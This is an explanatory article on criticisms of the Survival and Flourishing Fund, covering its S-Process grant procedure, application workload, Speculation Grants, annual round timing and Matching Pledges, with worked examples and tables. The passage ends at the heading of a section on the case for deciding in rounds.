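# Criticisms of the Survival and Flourishing Fund: Feedback, Timing, Application Burden and Recommender Conflicts

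## The fund and the path of an application

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a website and a recurring procedure for helping wealthy donors decide which organizations to support. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. In practice, most of the money goes to work on AI safety. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, investor and founding engineer of Skype.

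SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that Tallinn had given to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and co-founder of BERI, set it up with Tallinn's support. The last round of 2019 distributed $2.01 million. The 2025 round ended with $34.33 million in recommendations, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The payouts listed in SFF's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, plus those of 2025, total about $146 million for the rounds from late 2019 through 2025. This includes $9.62 million that a separate program, Lightspeed Grants, recommended in 2023 and that Tallinn asked SFF to announce with its own recommendations. The main round of 2026 totaled $63.64 million, against an advance estimate of $14–28 million.

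*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted 89 recipients by the kind of work they do and put AI's share of the 2025 money at 86 percent.

### Who holds the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" and mostly doesn't hold money of its own. In its general FAQ, SFF (2026) states that it publishes recommendations, which others pay for, and that it is not a grantmaking entity.

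SFF uses the term "Funder" for a donor whose money a round allocates and who has the final say on every grant. Tallinn was the only Funder in 2024 and 2025. SFF also announced him as the only Funder for the 2026 round, but its table of 2026 grants credits more than half of the entries jointly to Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Other donors took part earlier, including Jed McCaleb, a software entrepreneur who gave money through several rounds in 2020 and 2021.

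In its first two rounds, SFF drew on its own donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that pays out grants on the account holder's advice. SFF still has one at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the money for charities commonly passes through such accounts.

A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), runs the procedure and develops the software. SFC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Tallinn is its main client. SFC also pays the grants that go to companies.

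The "receiving charity" is the organization that receives the grant money. Many small research groups have no charitable status, so a registered charity, called a fiscal sponsor, takes the money on their behalf and passes it on. In 2025 one sponsor, Ashgro, Inc., was listed beside several AI safety projects in SFF's table.

An "SFF grant" involves several parties, and a criticism of SFF may concern only one of them. For example, SFF sets the rule on feedback, while Tallinn must approve the list of evaluators and can change their recommendations.

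### From the form to the evaluators

An applicant begins with the SFF Funding Rolling Application, a Google form that stays open all year. Charities in most countries can apply, as can companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. An independent researcher needs a fiscal sponsor first. The deadline for the 2026 main round was April 22, and later applications go to the next round.

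Submitting the form also requests a Speculation Grant, a faster grant that can arrive months before the round ends and guarantees the application a place in the round. Tallinn or an SFF advisor chooses the Speculators who approve these grants, and many of them remain anonymous. Speculators have until two weeks after the deadline to approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports in its information for 2026 applicants that more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant.

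The application then goes to the Recommenders, who evaluate it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the Funders agree on four to twelve Recommenders for each round. The 2025 round had twelve. Nine let SFF publish their names, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the podcast host Nathan Labenz, and three stayed anonymous. The membership partly changes from round to round. Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman, all named in 2025, also appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

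SFF requires Recommenders to skim every application that has a Speculation Grant, but not to evaluate each one fully, on the grounds that their time is limited. Such an application therefore gets a careful reading only if a Recommender finds it interesting enough to continue.

Since 2024 the main round has had three "tracks", which are groups of Recommenders with separate budgets. In 2025 the Main Track had six people. The Freedom Track, which is about AI and concentrations of authority, had three, and so did the Fairness Track, which is about using AI to empower the disempowered. An applicant can flag an application for either specialized track or for both. The walls between them are low, since every Recommender may evaluate every eligible application. (The themed rounds that SFF added in 2026, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, are different: each has its own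 Recommenders, who see only the applications for that theme.)

### How opinions become dollar amounts

SFF calls its procedure the S-Process. The S stands for "simulation", after the app at its center, and Critch and Tallinn developed it with Oliver Habryka, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge.

For each application, a Recommender enters a marginal utility function rather than a yes-or-no vote or a single sum. The function gives the Recommender's estimate of how much good each additional dollar to that organization would do, which normally falls as the grant grows. A Recommender might think that the first $100,000 keeps a good researcher employed, that the next $100,000 pays for a less urgent hire, and that anything above $300,000 would go unspent. The app can use the function to work out what the Recommender would want under a small or large budget.

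In this made-up case, two Recommenders, X and Y, evaluate two organizations, A and B. The numbers are each Recommender's estimates of how much good each dollar of an organization's first $100,000 would do.

| | Organization A | Organization B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommender X | 10 | 6 |
| Recommender Y | 0 | 8 |
| Average of the two | 5 | 7 |

Suppose two recommenders, X and Y, each direct $100,000 to the applicant they think will do the most good with it. X chooses A and Y chooses B, so A gets $100,000 even though Y thinks a grant to A is worthless. If they had instead pooled their scores and given the first $100,000 to the applicant with the highest combined score, B would have received it.

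SFF intends this result. It designed the S-Process to favor things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund over things that all of them like, and it warns readers that the published grants don't represent the group's average opinion. The usual argument for this approach, often called hits-based giving, is that the best projects can look odd to most experts, so a committee looking for consensus would miss them. The drawback is that funding decisions depend much more on one person's judgment.

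In 30 of the 88 lines in the 2025 table, all the money came from a single track, so organizations regularly get funded when the other two tracks have recommended nothing. The table doesn't show how many of these grants depended on a single person, because each track has three or six people and SFF doesn't publish their individual numbers.

In 2025 SFF also used a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated thirteenth participant whose utility functions are the equally weighted average of the other twelve participants'. This has the opposite effect. It accounted for $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, got nothing from the Main Track and $7,000 from the Freedom Track, but $318,000 from the Fairness Track and $431,000 from the synthetic average. This pattern would fit an organization that many Recommenders rate fairly well but few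 rate at the top.

The Recommenders debate the applications over a series of meetings and revise their functions, which become final at the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the Funder fills in functions that express how much he values letting each Recommender allocate an additional dollar. Recommenders whom Tallinn trusts more therefore direct more money. The app combines the two sets of functions and simulates many ways of dividing the budget among the Recommenders.

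The amounts attributed to each track can differ widely from SFF's estimates. SFF had estimated $2–4 million for the Freedom Track in 2025, but its three Recommenders accounted for $13.99 million, nearly as much as the $14.97 million from the six people on the Main Track. The Fairness Track had the same estimate and accounted for $1.8 million. SFF doesn't explain the gap, which could come from Tallinn's weights or from the changes he made at the end. The Freedom Track's money also did not go mainly to applications about freedom. Applications flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million from all sources, while those flagged for neither freedom nor fairness received $18.91 million. SFF concedes that Recommenders crossed the track boundaries so much that the distinction lost some of its meaning.

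After the simulation, the Funder can adjust the amounts by hand, and he can also make grants that the S-Process didn't endorse. SFC also decides which proposed grants to facilitate and which to object to, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel*.

### The table and the payment

SFF then publishes its table, and applicants hear the outcome. The line for AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers to the field work on research projects in teams, shows how to read it. In 2025 it looked like this:

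| Entry | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Main Track | $0 |
| Freedom Track | $200,000 |
| Fairness Track | $0 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $0 |
| Total recommended | $200,000 |
| Part already awarded as a Speculation Grant | $20,000 |
| Part that depends on outside donations | $110,000 |

The Speculation Grant counts toward the total. If it is larger than the final recommendation, the organization keeps the full grant. The Secure AI Project, a policy group, for example, had a Speculation Grant of $520,000 and a final recommendation of $383,000. Overpayments like this explain why SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million in 2025 after recommending $34.33 million.

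The $110,000 is a Matching Pledge, which SFF introduced that year. Tallinn would pay AI Safety Camp one dollar for each dollar it raised elsewhere by March 31, 2026, up to that amount. Applicants choose whether to take part and at what rate, from 25 cents to four dollars per outside dollar. The algorithm gave those who took part a boost, taking into account the outside money their pledges might attract. Matching Pledges made up $9.71 million of the 2025 recommendations, so more than a quarter of the total depended on what recipients could raise from others.

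That leaves $90,000 for AI Safety Camp with no fundraising condition, including the $20,000 Speculation Grant. Ashgro is the receiving charity for the whole $200,000.

Some lines also carry an asterisk, which means that a Recommender wished to disendorse the grant publicly, or two asterisks if two or more did. The grant stays on the list despite the objection. Only two of the 2025 recommendations are marked this way. The $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology has one asterisk, and the $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio has two.

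For the 2026 main round, SFF expected the announcement in September and payment by the end of the year. Before being paid, companies go through background checks, which can take one to three months. SFF also tries to interest other donors in what Tallinn left unfunded through a second list of recommendations, such as its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

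### Where the complaints arise

Four complaints about SFF concern different stages of an application, and SFF's own documents give grounds for all of them. SFF publishes its timetable and its rule on feedback, while the complaints about workload and conflicts are inferences from its application requirements and from how it selects and uses Recommenders.

1. Applicants do a lot of work for an uncertain result. This arises at the form and the Speculation Grant request, before any Recommender has to look at the application.
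2. Rounds are too rare and too slow. This concerns the calendar as a whole: SFF ran two rounds a year from 2020 through 2023 and has run one main round a year since, and a round takes six to eight months from launch to announcement.
3. Recommenders judge a field in which they have friends and colleagues. This arises while they read, meet and enter their numbers.
4. Rejected applicants don't learn why. This arises once the table is out, because SFF gives feedback only to organizations that it has recommended for funding.

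## What applicants must prepare and the first screening

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not estimate how long its application takes. In 2026, it tells applicants only that this "depends on a variety of factors". No applicant seems to have published how many hours they spent either, so the complaint that SFF asks for too much work is based mainly on the forms themselves.

### The forms

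In 2021 SFF warned applicants that they might need several sittings just to collect the information. The warning stands near the top of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF org funding application for 2021-H2*, the form for the second round of that year. The form has 26 required fields before the closing permissions. Many of them take seconds, such as a name, a country or a tax number. The slow part is a set of documents, which the applicant has to put online where anyone with the link can open them:

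- a "long-form" attachment, on SFF's template, about the organization's history and how its plans relate to SFF's mission
- an organization chart with arrows for who reports to whom
- an anonymized list of pay for all the staff whom the grant might support
- a budget of a page or less
- proof that the receiving charity is a charity

Most of the other questions are about money. The applicant names the smallest grant worth having and a base amount it is fairly sure it can use, and it can add a maximum. It states how confident it is in its spending plan, in percentages if possible. It also explains what it would do with about half the money, which other funders it is approaching, and why it thinks earlier funders turned it down. The statement of purpose is only one to three sentences on how the organization will improve humanity's long-term prospects.

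Much of this has a use later on. A Recommender has to draw a marginal utility function, and that is guesswork without knowing what the first $50,000 would pay for and what the next $50,000 would add. Recommenders look at the pay lists too. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recalls that others in the round paid a lot of attention to salaries, out of worry that they were too high. (Mowshowitz worries more that charities pay too little.)

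The Survival and Flourishing Fund's application form grew after 2021. The *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application* has 31 required fields and dates from 2024 or later, since it includes questions about the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The five new required fields cover the applicant's preferred round, the two tracks, overhead charges and recent funding sources. After completing this form, a charity also had to fill in the Speculation Grant Application and win that grant before it could enter a round.

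SFF has since replaced both with the SFF Funding Rolling Application, which is open to companies as well as charities. Applicants indicate their tracks, choose how widely SFF may share their material and can complete a section on Matching Pledges.

Returning applicants have had less work than newcomers. Under both of the older forms, an organization that had applied before could update its old long-form attachment and resubmit it, while a first-time applicant had to write the whole attachment from scratch.

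The 2026 theme rounds add a short supplemental form. In the *SFF Supplemental Climate Change Application*, applicants explain how their proposal fits the theme, name the area they work in, list milestones for the next 12 months and describe past projects. Three of these answers are limited to 1,000 characters each, or roughly 500 words in total. An optional question covers how the work would lead to a lower atmospheric temperature.

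The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Supplemental Animal Welfare Application* has the same core and an optional question about AI. The fund's *SFF Supplemental Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment Application* ends with a required question about how the organization will account for the equitable distribution of any enhancement it helps to create. A group that has already finished the main form could perhaps complete any of these in an evening to enter a round that SFF expected to distribute $2–4 million.

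### A legal home for the money

Some applicants have more to arrange before they start writing. A nonprofit project needs charity status or a charity to host it, and a company must be incorporated and have a bank account. Independent researchers must already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor when they apply. In its older forms, SFF asked applicants to confirm this agreement and provide the sponsor's tax number and a link verifying its status.

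A researcher has to persuade a charity to take on the project before learning whether any Speculator is interested. SFF doesn't help with the search for alternatives either. In its general FAQ, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) rules out individual guidance on other funders. The form for the 2021 round directed individuals without a charity to SAF, a separate program that made individual grants, but the later charity form has no such referral.

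SFF has a reason for the rule, since it recommends grants only to charities and companies, and a grant without an eligible recipient is difficult to make. But the cost falls very unevenly. For a university lab or an established institute the requirement amounts to a few lines of the form. For one person with a research plan, it means finding and negotiating with an organization that will probably charge a fee. (SFF caps overhead in the older charity form, at 15 percent of the request, but only for charities with 100 or more employees.)

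Before writing a budget, companies should check whether they can accept SFF's intellectual property terms. By default, its grants require recipients to release all intellectual property openly, with some exceptions, such as designs whose security could suffer from publication.

### What SFF has done to reduce the work

Merging the two forms is the clearest improvement, since it removes a form for everyone who wants to enter a round. It doesn't help groups that want only a small, quick grant, because they still have to complete the full application. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledges this in *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025): "To get money faster, you have to provide more information, not less."

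Applicants can submit year-round, which lets a small team write its application in a quiet month but doesn't reduce the amount of writing. This flexibility is less useful because SFF also advises that the chance of a Speculation Grant is generally best while a round is open.

The confirmation email has a link for changing answers later. An applicant who hires someone or wins another grant after applying can update a few fields instead of starting over, which probably saves an hour or two and makes applying early less risky.

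The preview document may save the most effort for people who should not apply, because they can read the questions, see that they lack a fiscal sponsor or a budget, and stop. It also replaces an awkward workaround from the older forms, in which SFF suggested printing the application and using it as a checklist. Newcomers can read Open2C's *Survival and Flourishing Fund (successful)*, which reproduces a successful application verbatim on SFF's long-form template.

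Even with these changes, SFF still collects the full application before screening it, so an applicant rejected at the first step has written as much as one who receives a million dollars. A short inquiry, followed by a full form for those who pass, would spare rejected applicants most of the work but add a step and some delay for everyone else.

### Why applicants write more than they have to

SFF marks some parts of the form as optional, but applicants have good reasons to fill them in. One such part in older forms is the "ambitious request", a second, larger sum with its own one-page budget and statement of confidence.

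In 2021, asking for more money was close to a winning strategy. Mowshowitz, who was a Recommender that year too, wrote at the time that the S-Process rewarded large requests. It did so because the app let Recommenders enter only three things about an organization: the value of the first dollar, the point at which more money would stop being useful, and the shape of the curve between them.

Suppose the Recommender's curve falls in a straight line from 10 for the first dollar to zero at the amount the applicant requested, and the round's money runs out when the next dollar is worth 5. Each applicant then gets half of what it asked for. An organization that asks for $100,000 gets $50,000, but the same organization would get $250,000 if it asked for $500,000, even though its work is no better.

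By 2024 the app let Recommenders build the curve from several straight segments, so they could give an organization's first $100,000 a very high value and everything after that almost none. Mowshowitz made a separate pass through the applications to check whether each request was a reasonable size for its context, and tried to reward modest ones, because many applicants were asking for far more than they had ever spent. He guesses that a larger request still brings in more money on average, though less than before, and reports that asking for more "definitely actively backfired with at least one recommender".

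Including an ambitious plan may reduce an applicant's funding, but so may leaving it out, depending on who the Recommenders are. SFF doesn't announce their identities in advance, and some remain anonymous even afterwards.

The other incentive is to be legible, meaning that a stranger can quickly grasp the applicant's case and check it against sources the stranger already trusts. Mowshowitz had also pointed this out in 2021, and by 2024 many applicants were visibly trying to be legible. He was most confident when he had one hard-to-fake signal: someone he trusted worked on the project or vouched for it, or the group had an accomplishment he could verify, often personally.

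A group that Recommenders already know has that signal without extra work. An unknown group has to rely on links, results and references instead, which may not work. Mowshowitz asks himself whether this creates a problem of insiders and outsiders and answers "Oh, hell yes", adding that he tried to correct for it but probably not enough. Newcomers who write the long-form attachment from scratch therefore also have the most to explain in it.

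Matching Pledges are another optional part of the application that applicants can't safely ignore, because those who opt in get a boost. Filling in the extra lines on the form takes less work than raising the outside money, which the organization has to do after a successful application.

### What the 95 percent figure means

About 40 Speculators do the first screening. In February 2025 they had a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the program began, and a typical Speculator could approve about $400,000. Each can approve a grant alone, so an applicant needs to convince only one of them. According to Mowshowitz, applicants needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to enter the 2024 round.

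Speculators have a reason to be choosy. SFF refills their budgets according to how highly the next round values their grants. In SFF's own example, a Speculator named Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an organization, which leaves her with $150,000. The Recommenders' functions later put the value of that grant at $33,000, measured in dollars as good as the best one in the round. Tallinn has set aside enough money to credit Speculators with three times that value, so Alice gets $99,000 and ends with $249,000. Had the Recommenders thought the grant worthless, she would have stayed at $150,000. (This is a budget for recommending grants, and Alice never receives the money herself.)

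Speculators can fund applications that are unlikely to do well in the main round, but those who do so often will have less to give next time. The first screening therefore tends to favor applications that Speculators expect to do well in that round.

SFF's figure of over 95 percent covers only applications that reached evaluation, so it doesn't show how many applicants pass the first screening. Because applications normally reach evaluation by receiving a Speculation Grant, the figure would be high no matter how many applicants the Speculators had turned away.

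Suppose Recommenders evaluated 150 applications in one round, and 143 of them had a Speculation Grant. These numbers are invented but fit SFF's statement.

| Applications submitted | Share of evaluated applications with a Speculation Grant | Share of all applicants who got one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 95% | 72% |
| 500 | 95% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 14% |

The middle column stays the same across the rows, while an applicant's chances fall by four fifths. Knowing which row applies would require the number of submissions, which SFF doesn't report in its announcements.

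Public information on pass rates is patchy. In 2021, before the Speculation Grant requirement, *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described SFF's acceptance rate as relatively high but gave no number. Mowshowitz counts "well over 100" charities left after the screening in 2024, several times as many as he saw in 2021. He also saw requests as a Speculator, and he calls the requirement "a strong quality filter" that greatly raised the average quality of the remaining applications. It could hardly do that without removing many applications, so the true pass rate is probably well below 95 percent, though how far below is unknown.

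The few applications evaluated without a Speculation Grant were "whitelisted", meaning that a Recommender added them directly to the round. A Recommender can do this only if the application arrived on time, and SFF says it is rare. SFF tells Recommenders to view all applications but requires them to review only those with a Speculation Grant, so an applicant whom no Speculator has funded depends on a Recommender noticing their application in the list.

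After the deadline for approving Speculation Grants, SFF notifies applicants who didn't get one. Their applications stay on file and have what SFF calls "a small chance" of approval for the next round. SFF advises applying again after the current round, because a new application is more visible to Speculators.

### How closely Recommenders read

Mowshowitz describes how he applied SFF's skimming rule in 2024. For most organizations, he read the application once, looked at some of the links, decided the group was very unlikely to reach his bar and entered his numbers on that basis. For others, he wrote to contacts or arranged a phone call, but even the best cases mostly got 30 to 60 minutes on the phone, and he rarely spent more time than that on them outside the call.

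Discussion couldn't make up for this, because each track had only three or four three-hour meetings. Even if a track's members had spent four full meetings on just 100 applications, and divided the time equally, each application would have had about seven minutes.

Mowshowitz assumes that most Recommenders worked substantially more than they had agreed to, and he still found the time nowhere near enough. He apologizes to applicants whose projects might have convinced him if he had investigated them further. His account describes one person's experience of one round, but anyone with that many applications would have about as little time for each.

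This makes the length of the application harder to defend. SFF has every applicant prepare an organization chart, a pay list and detailed answers about other funders, but for most applicants a Recommender may never open half of this material. The detail is useful for the minority of applicants that someone investigates, and SFF could ask them for it at that point.

### Whether applying is worth the hours

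Mowshowitz nevertheless tells outsiders to apply, because the ratio of benefit to cost is "off the charts". A rough calculation shows when he is right. An applicant's expected return per hour is

$$\frac{p\,q\,G + p\,(1-q)\,S}{h}$$

In the table, *p* is the chance of a Speculation Grant, *q* is the chance that the round then recommends a larger total *G*, and *h* is the hours of work. The Speculation Grant, *S*, is $10,000 throughout, the threshold Mowshowitz gives, and the applicant keeps it even if the round recommends nothing. Every other input is an assumption.

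| Applicant | *p* | *q* | *G* | *h* | Expected return per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Returning organization | 60% | 60% | $200,000 | 10 | $7,440 |
| Credible newcomer | 15% | 50% | $100,000 | 40 | $206 |
| Long shot without a fiscal sponsor | 2% | 30% | $50,000 | 60 | $7 |

The newcomer's expected return is $7,500 from the round and $750 from the Speculation Grant, a total of $8,250 for 40 hours of work. If the applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, the application costs $2,000, which a 2 percent chance of $100,000 would cover. Mowshowitz's advice therefore holds for this applicant even if the odds are much worse than those in the table.

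However, the organization has to do the work that a grant pays for, so a grant dollar is worth less than a dollar of income. If the newcomer values it at 20 cents, the return drops from $206 to about $41 an hour, and applying becomes an ordinary use of time. The long-shot applicant would do better to spend the 60 hours elsewhere. But first-time applicants can't easily tell which row applies to them, because SFF publishes no pass rate and declines to advise people on their chances.

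The calculation is different for the field as a whole, since one applicant's gain is mostly another's loss. If 500 groups had each spent 40 hours on the 2025 round, they would have spent 20,000 hours in total, or ten years of full-time work. At $50 an hour, that time would be worth $1 million, or about 3 percent of the $34.33 million recommended, which is not excessive for deciding where the money goes. But about 88 groups were funded, so the other 412 would have spent more than 80 percent of those hours without getting a grant.

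## How often rounds run and how long money takes

SFF accepts applications all year but decides on them in rounds, so an applicant waits for the next deadline and then for the Recommenders to finish. Both waits have become longer since 2023.

### From two rounds a year to one

The totals through 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The 2025 total comes from the fund's announcement of that round's results, and the 2026 total comes from its home page.

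| Year | General rounds | Other rounds | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 1 | – | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | 2 | – | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | 2 | – | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | 2 | – | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | 2 | Lightspeed Grants, run separately | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | 1 | 1, on AI hardware | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | 1 | – | $34.9 million |
| 2026 | 1 | 3 theme rounds | $63.6 million, main round only |

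SFF's list of past rounds doesn't include deadlines, announcement dates or a reason for dropping the second round. Fewer rounds haven't meant less money, at least after the first year. SFF distributed more in the single round of 2025 than in any earlier year except 2023.

Small projects lost more than one funding opportunity in 2024. In the second half of 2023, Lightspeed Grants ran at the same time as SFF's own round. The two had different evaluators, but Tallinn was the largest donor to both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) table for that half-year includes Lightspeed awards as small as $1,000, many of them listed under one researcher's surname. The extra round in 2024 did not replace these opportunities, because it accepted only proposals on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which build checks on the use of AI chips into the hardware.

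The 2026 calendar looks busier, with four rounds. These are the dates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave applicants:

| 2026 round | Deadline | Results expected | Payment expected by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | April 22 | September | End of 2026 |
| Climate change | June 10 | End of November | End of March 2027 |
| Animal welfare | June 24 | End of November | End of March 2027 |
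| Human self-enhancement | July 8 | End of November | End of March 2027 |

Most applicants, though, still get one chance a year. A lab that studies how to make language models honest, for example, gains nothing from a climate round. A group that wants to enter more than one round needs a separate project for each, with its own team, plan and budget.

It's unclear whether SFF kept to this timetable. By November 16 its home page showed the main round's results, but not the date SFF announced them. Applicants who met the April deadline therefore waited just under seven months at most. On November 21, with nine days left in the timetable for the theme rounds, SFF's grant list had no awards labelled as theme-round grants.

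### How long a decision takes

SFF says a round takes six to eight months from opening to the announcement of results. People who apply near the deadline skip the early part of the round, so they wait about as long as the evaluation takes, which SFF says is up to three to five months.

Manifund, a charity that runs an online platform for funding projects, reported waiting about five months for SFF's decision in 2024, which fits the upper end of the range. It had asked for up to $1.2 million and got $90,000. It said the wait had been closer to two or three months in earlier years, and guessed that SFF was unusually slow in 2024 because SFF was changing its process.

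SFF changed a lot in 2024, when it introduced the tracks. But the 2026 timetable again allows about five months between the deadline and the results, so the slower pace seems to have become normal.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of 2024 grants, Manifund had already been awarded $60,000 of the $90,000 as a Speculation Grant, so the end of the round brought only another $30,000. The delay therefore hurt Manifund's bank balance less than it might seem. The early award didn't help much with planning, because for five months Manifund couldn't know whether the final figure would be close to $1.2 million or close to nothing.

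Manifund prides itself on moving money quickly, so it may mind a delay more than most applicants. Other applicants don't seem to have published their dates, so the main evidence of actual waits is one account of one round. The complaint that rounds are too rare is an inference from SFF's calendar.

### Missing the deadline by a day

If an AI safety group applied on April 23, 2026, one day late, SFF would hold its application for the next round. If SFF repeats the 2026 calendar in 2027, the group would hear in September 2027, about 17 months after applying, and might not have the money until the end of that year. A group that applied one day earlier could expect an answer in about five months.

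Few applicants will be that unlucky, but the same arithmetic gives the wait for an ordinary one. If deadlines are *T* months apart and a decision takes *E* months after the deadline, an applicant who is ready at a random point in the year waits

$$\frac{T}{2} + E$$

months on average, and *T* + *E* at worst. The table uses Manifund's figures for the older rounds, taking the middle of two to three months, and the 2026 timetable for the newer ones.

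| Calendar | Months between deadlines | Months to decide | Average wait | Longest wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two rounds a year | 6 | 2.5 | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| One round a year | 12 | 5 | 11 months | 17 months |

So the average wait has roughly doubled. Organizations that plan ahead can shorten their wait by applying just before the deadline. The calculation applies to people who can't time their applications this way, such as a researcher whose job has just ended or a team with an idea prompted by a new AI model.

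A long wait is expensive for any group with staff. A group of three that spends $30,000 a month needs $150,000 in reserve to survive for five months and $510,000 to survive for 17. The larger sum is about twice what a typical organization on SFF's 2025 list was awarded. A group with that much in reserve has little need to hurry, but others have to find other money, let people go or never hire them. Even when nobody's salary is at risk, a long wait makes hiring harder because a good candidate won't wait a year for a job. Manifund says that grantees in general can often start hiring a month sooner if they hear a month sooner.

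An annual round is easier on established organizations. They can apply each April for the following year's budget and hear back in September, which roughly fits the way many charities already budget.

Applicants have to rely on one result for a year, and results vary a lot. SFF recommended $1.15 million for the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, in 2024 and $289,000 in 2025. (The center kept a larger Speculation Grant of about $434,000.) Over the same period, the recommendation for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, rose from $54,000 to $1.6 million. Changes in what each group asked for may explain part of this. SFF tells rejected applicants that a new round will probably bring different readers with different opinions, but they now have to wait a year for that round.

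### How much Speculation Grants help

Speculation Grants don't have to wait for a round, so some money goes out early. Of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025, $6.15 million (18 percent) had already been paid this way, as had $3.99 million (21 percent) of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024.

The typical recipient got less help than those totals suggest. These medians cover the lines in SFF's tables that show a Speculation Grant:

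| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines with a Speculation Grant | 71 of 80 | 82 of 88 |
| Median Speculation Grant | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Median final recommendation for the same lines | $135,000 | $267,000 |

In both years the typical Speculation Grant was about 15 percent of the typical final recommendation. A grant of $20,000 might pay one researcher for two or three months, which is shorter than the wait for a decision. In 2024, 21 of the 71 grants were for exactly $10,000, which Mowshowitz gives as the minimum for entering that round. Grants of that size mostly serve to qualify applicants for the round. Only seven were that small in 2025, so Speculation Grants have become more useful as funding.

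A few large awards also raise the totals. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does policy work, received a $1.12 million Speculation Grant, more than a quarter of the recommended money that SFF had paid early. Without it, the early share for 2024 would fall from 21 to about 17 percent.

The share of money that arrived early also varied widely in 2025. Twenty recipients had a Speculation Grant worth at least half of their final recommendation, and for ten of them it covered the whole amount or more. The round's slowness hardly mattered to these 20. Another 20 had a tenth or less. The research program PIBBSS, for example, had $20,000 early and had to wait for the rest of its final recommendation of just over $1 million.

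Speculation Grants aren't always quick either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that most applicants hear within a few weeks to a month, but it doesn't promise a date. After a Speculator approves a grant, the charity usually has its money within about 20 business days, though checks by the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. A charity can therefore be paid about two months after applying, but long checks can stretch that to four or five months, by which time a round that was open when it applied might be over.

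The annual calendar may slow down this route too, because SFF refills Speculators' budgets only after a round. For the 2026 main round, only grants approved by May 6 counted. A Speculator who approved an ordinary AI safety grant on May 7 would get no credit for it until the next round's results, in September 2027 if the calendar repeats. Speculators running low on budget therefore have a reason to save what is left. SFF doesn't say that they do this, but it would fit SFF's advice that applicants have the best chance while a round is open.

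This matters most for the group that applied on April 23. Unless its project suits a theme round, a Speculation Grant is the only SFF money it can apply for and receive that year, and it is applying just as the Speculators have less incentive to spend.

### Money that arrives only if others give

For some recipients the announcement starts another wait, because 28 percent of the money recommended in 2025 took the form of Matching Pledges.

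SFF lists $8.83 million of the $9.71 million in a table of 29 pledges. (Speculators had already awarded the other $0.88 million, also on matching terms.) The organizations chose their own deadlines, and the money is spread fairly evenly over them:

| Deadline for outside donations | Organizations | Pledged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2025 | 4 | $1.88 million |
| March 31, 2026 | 7 | $2.00 million |
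| June 30, 2026 | 7 | $2.40 million |
| September 30, 2026 | 11 | $2.55 million |

Nearly a third of the money could therefore arrive as late as the fall of 2026, when SFF expected to announce the results of the next round.

At the matching rates in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, the 29 organizations would have to raise about $15.4 million to collect the full $8.83 million. Four organizations that chose the lowest rate, 25 cents from Tallinn for each outside dollar, would have to raise more than half of the $15.4 million. One of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had a recommendation of $756,000, made up of a $60,000 Speculation Grant and a $696,000 pledge. It needed $2.78 million from other donors to claim the whole pledge.

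In 12 of the 29 cases, the Speculation Grant and the pledge made up the entire recommendation. These organizations waited months for the round to finish and got no new money from it that they could count on. A charity can't safely rely on a pledge to sign an employment contract, at least until it knows its other donors will give.

The organizations agreed to this, and could have stayed out of the program or chosen a rate of four dollars for each outside dollar. But the algorithm's boost took the required outside money into account, so a lower rate presumably earned a larger boost. That gave applicants who wanted the highest possible figure in SFF's table a reason to choose a rate that made the money harder to collect.

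The harm from this depends on whether the recipient has other donors. An institute that raises $3 million every year can claim its pledge with donations it would have received anyway, so the condition adds little more than paperwork. A new group with no other donors may never receive the money. SFF hopes the pledges will make recipients less dependent on it, which could be worth some delay for a group that does find new donors.

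The share of conditional money fell in 2026. The amounts marked as pledges in SFF's grant list add up to about $9.0 million, or 14 percent of the main round's total. In the lines that credit both Tallinn and Moskovitz, only the first amount is ever marked, so Moskovitz's money apparently came without a matching condition.

### The case for deciding in rounds

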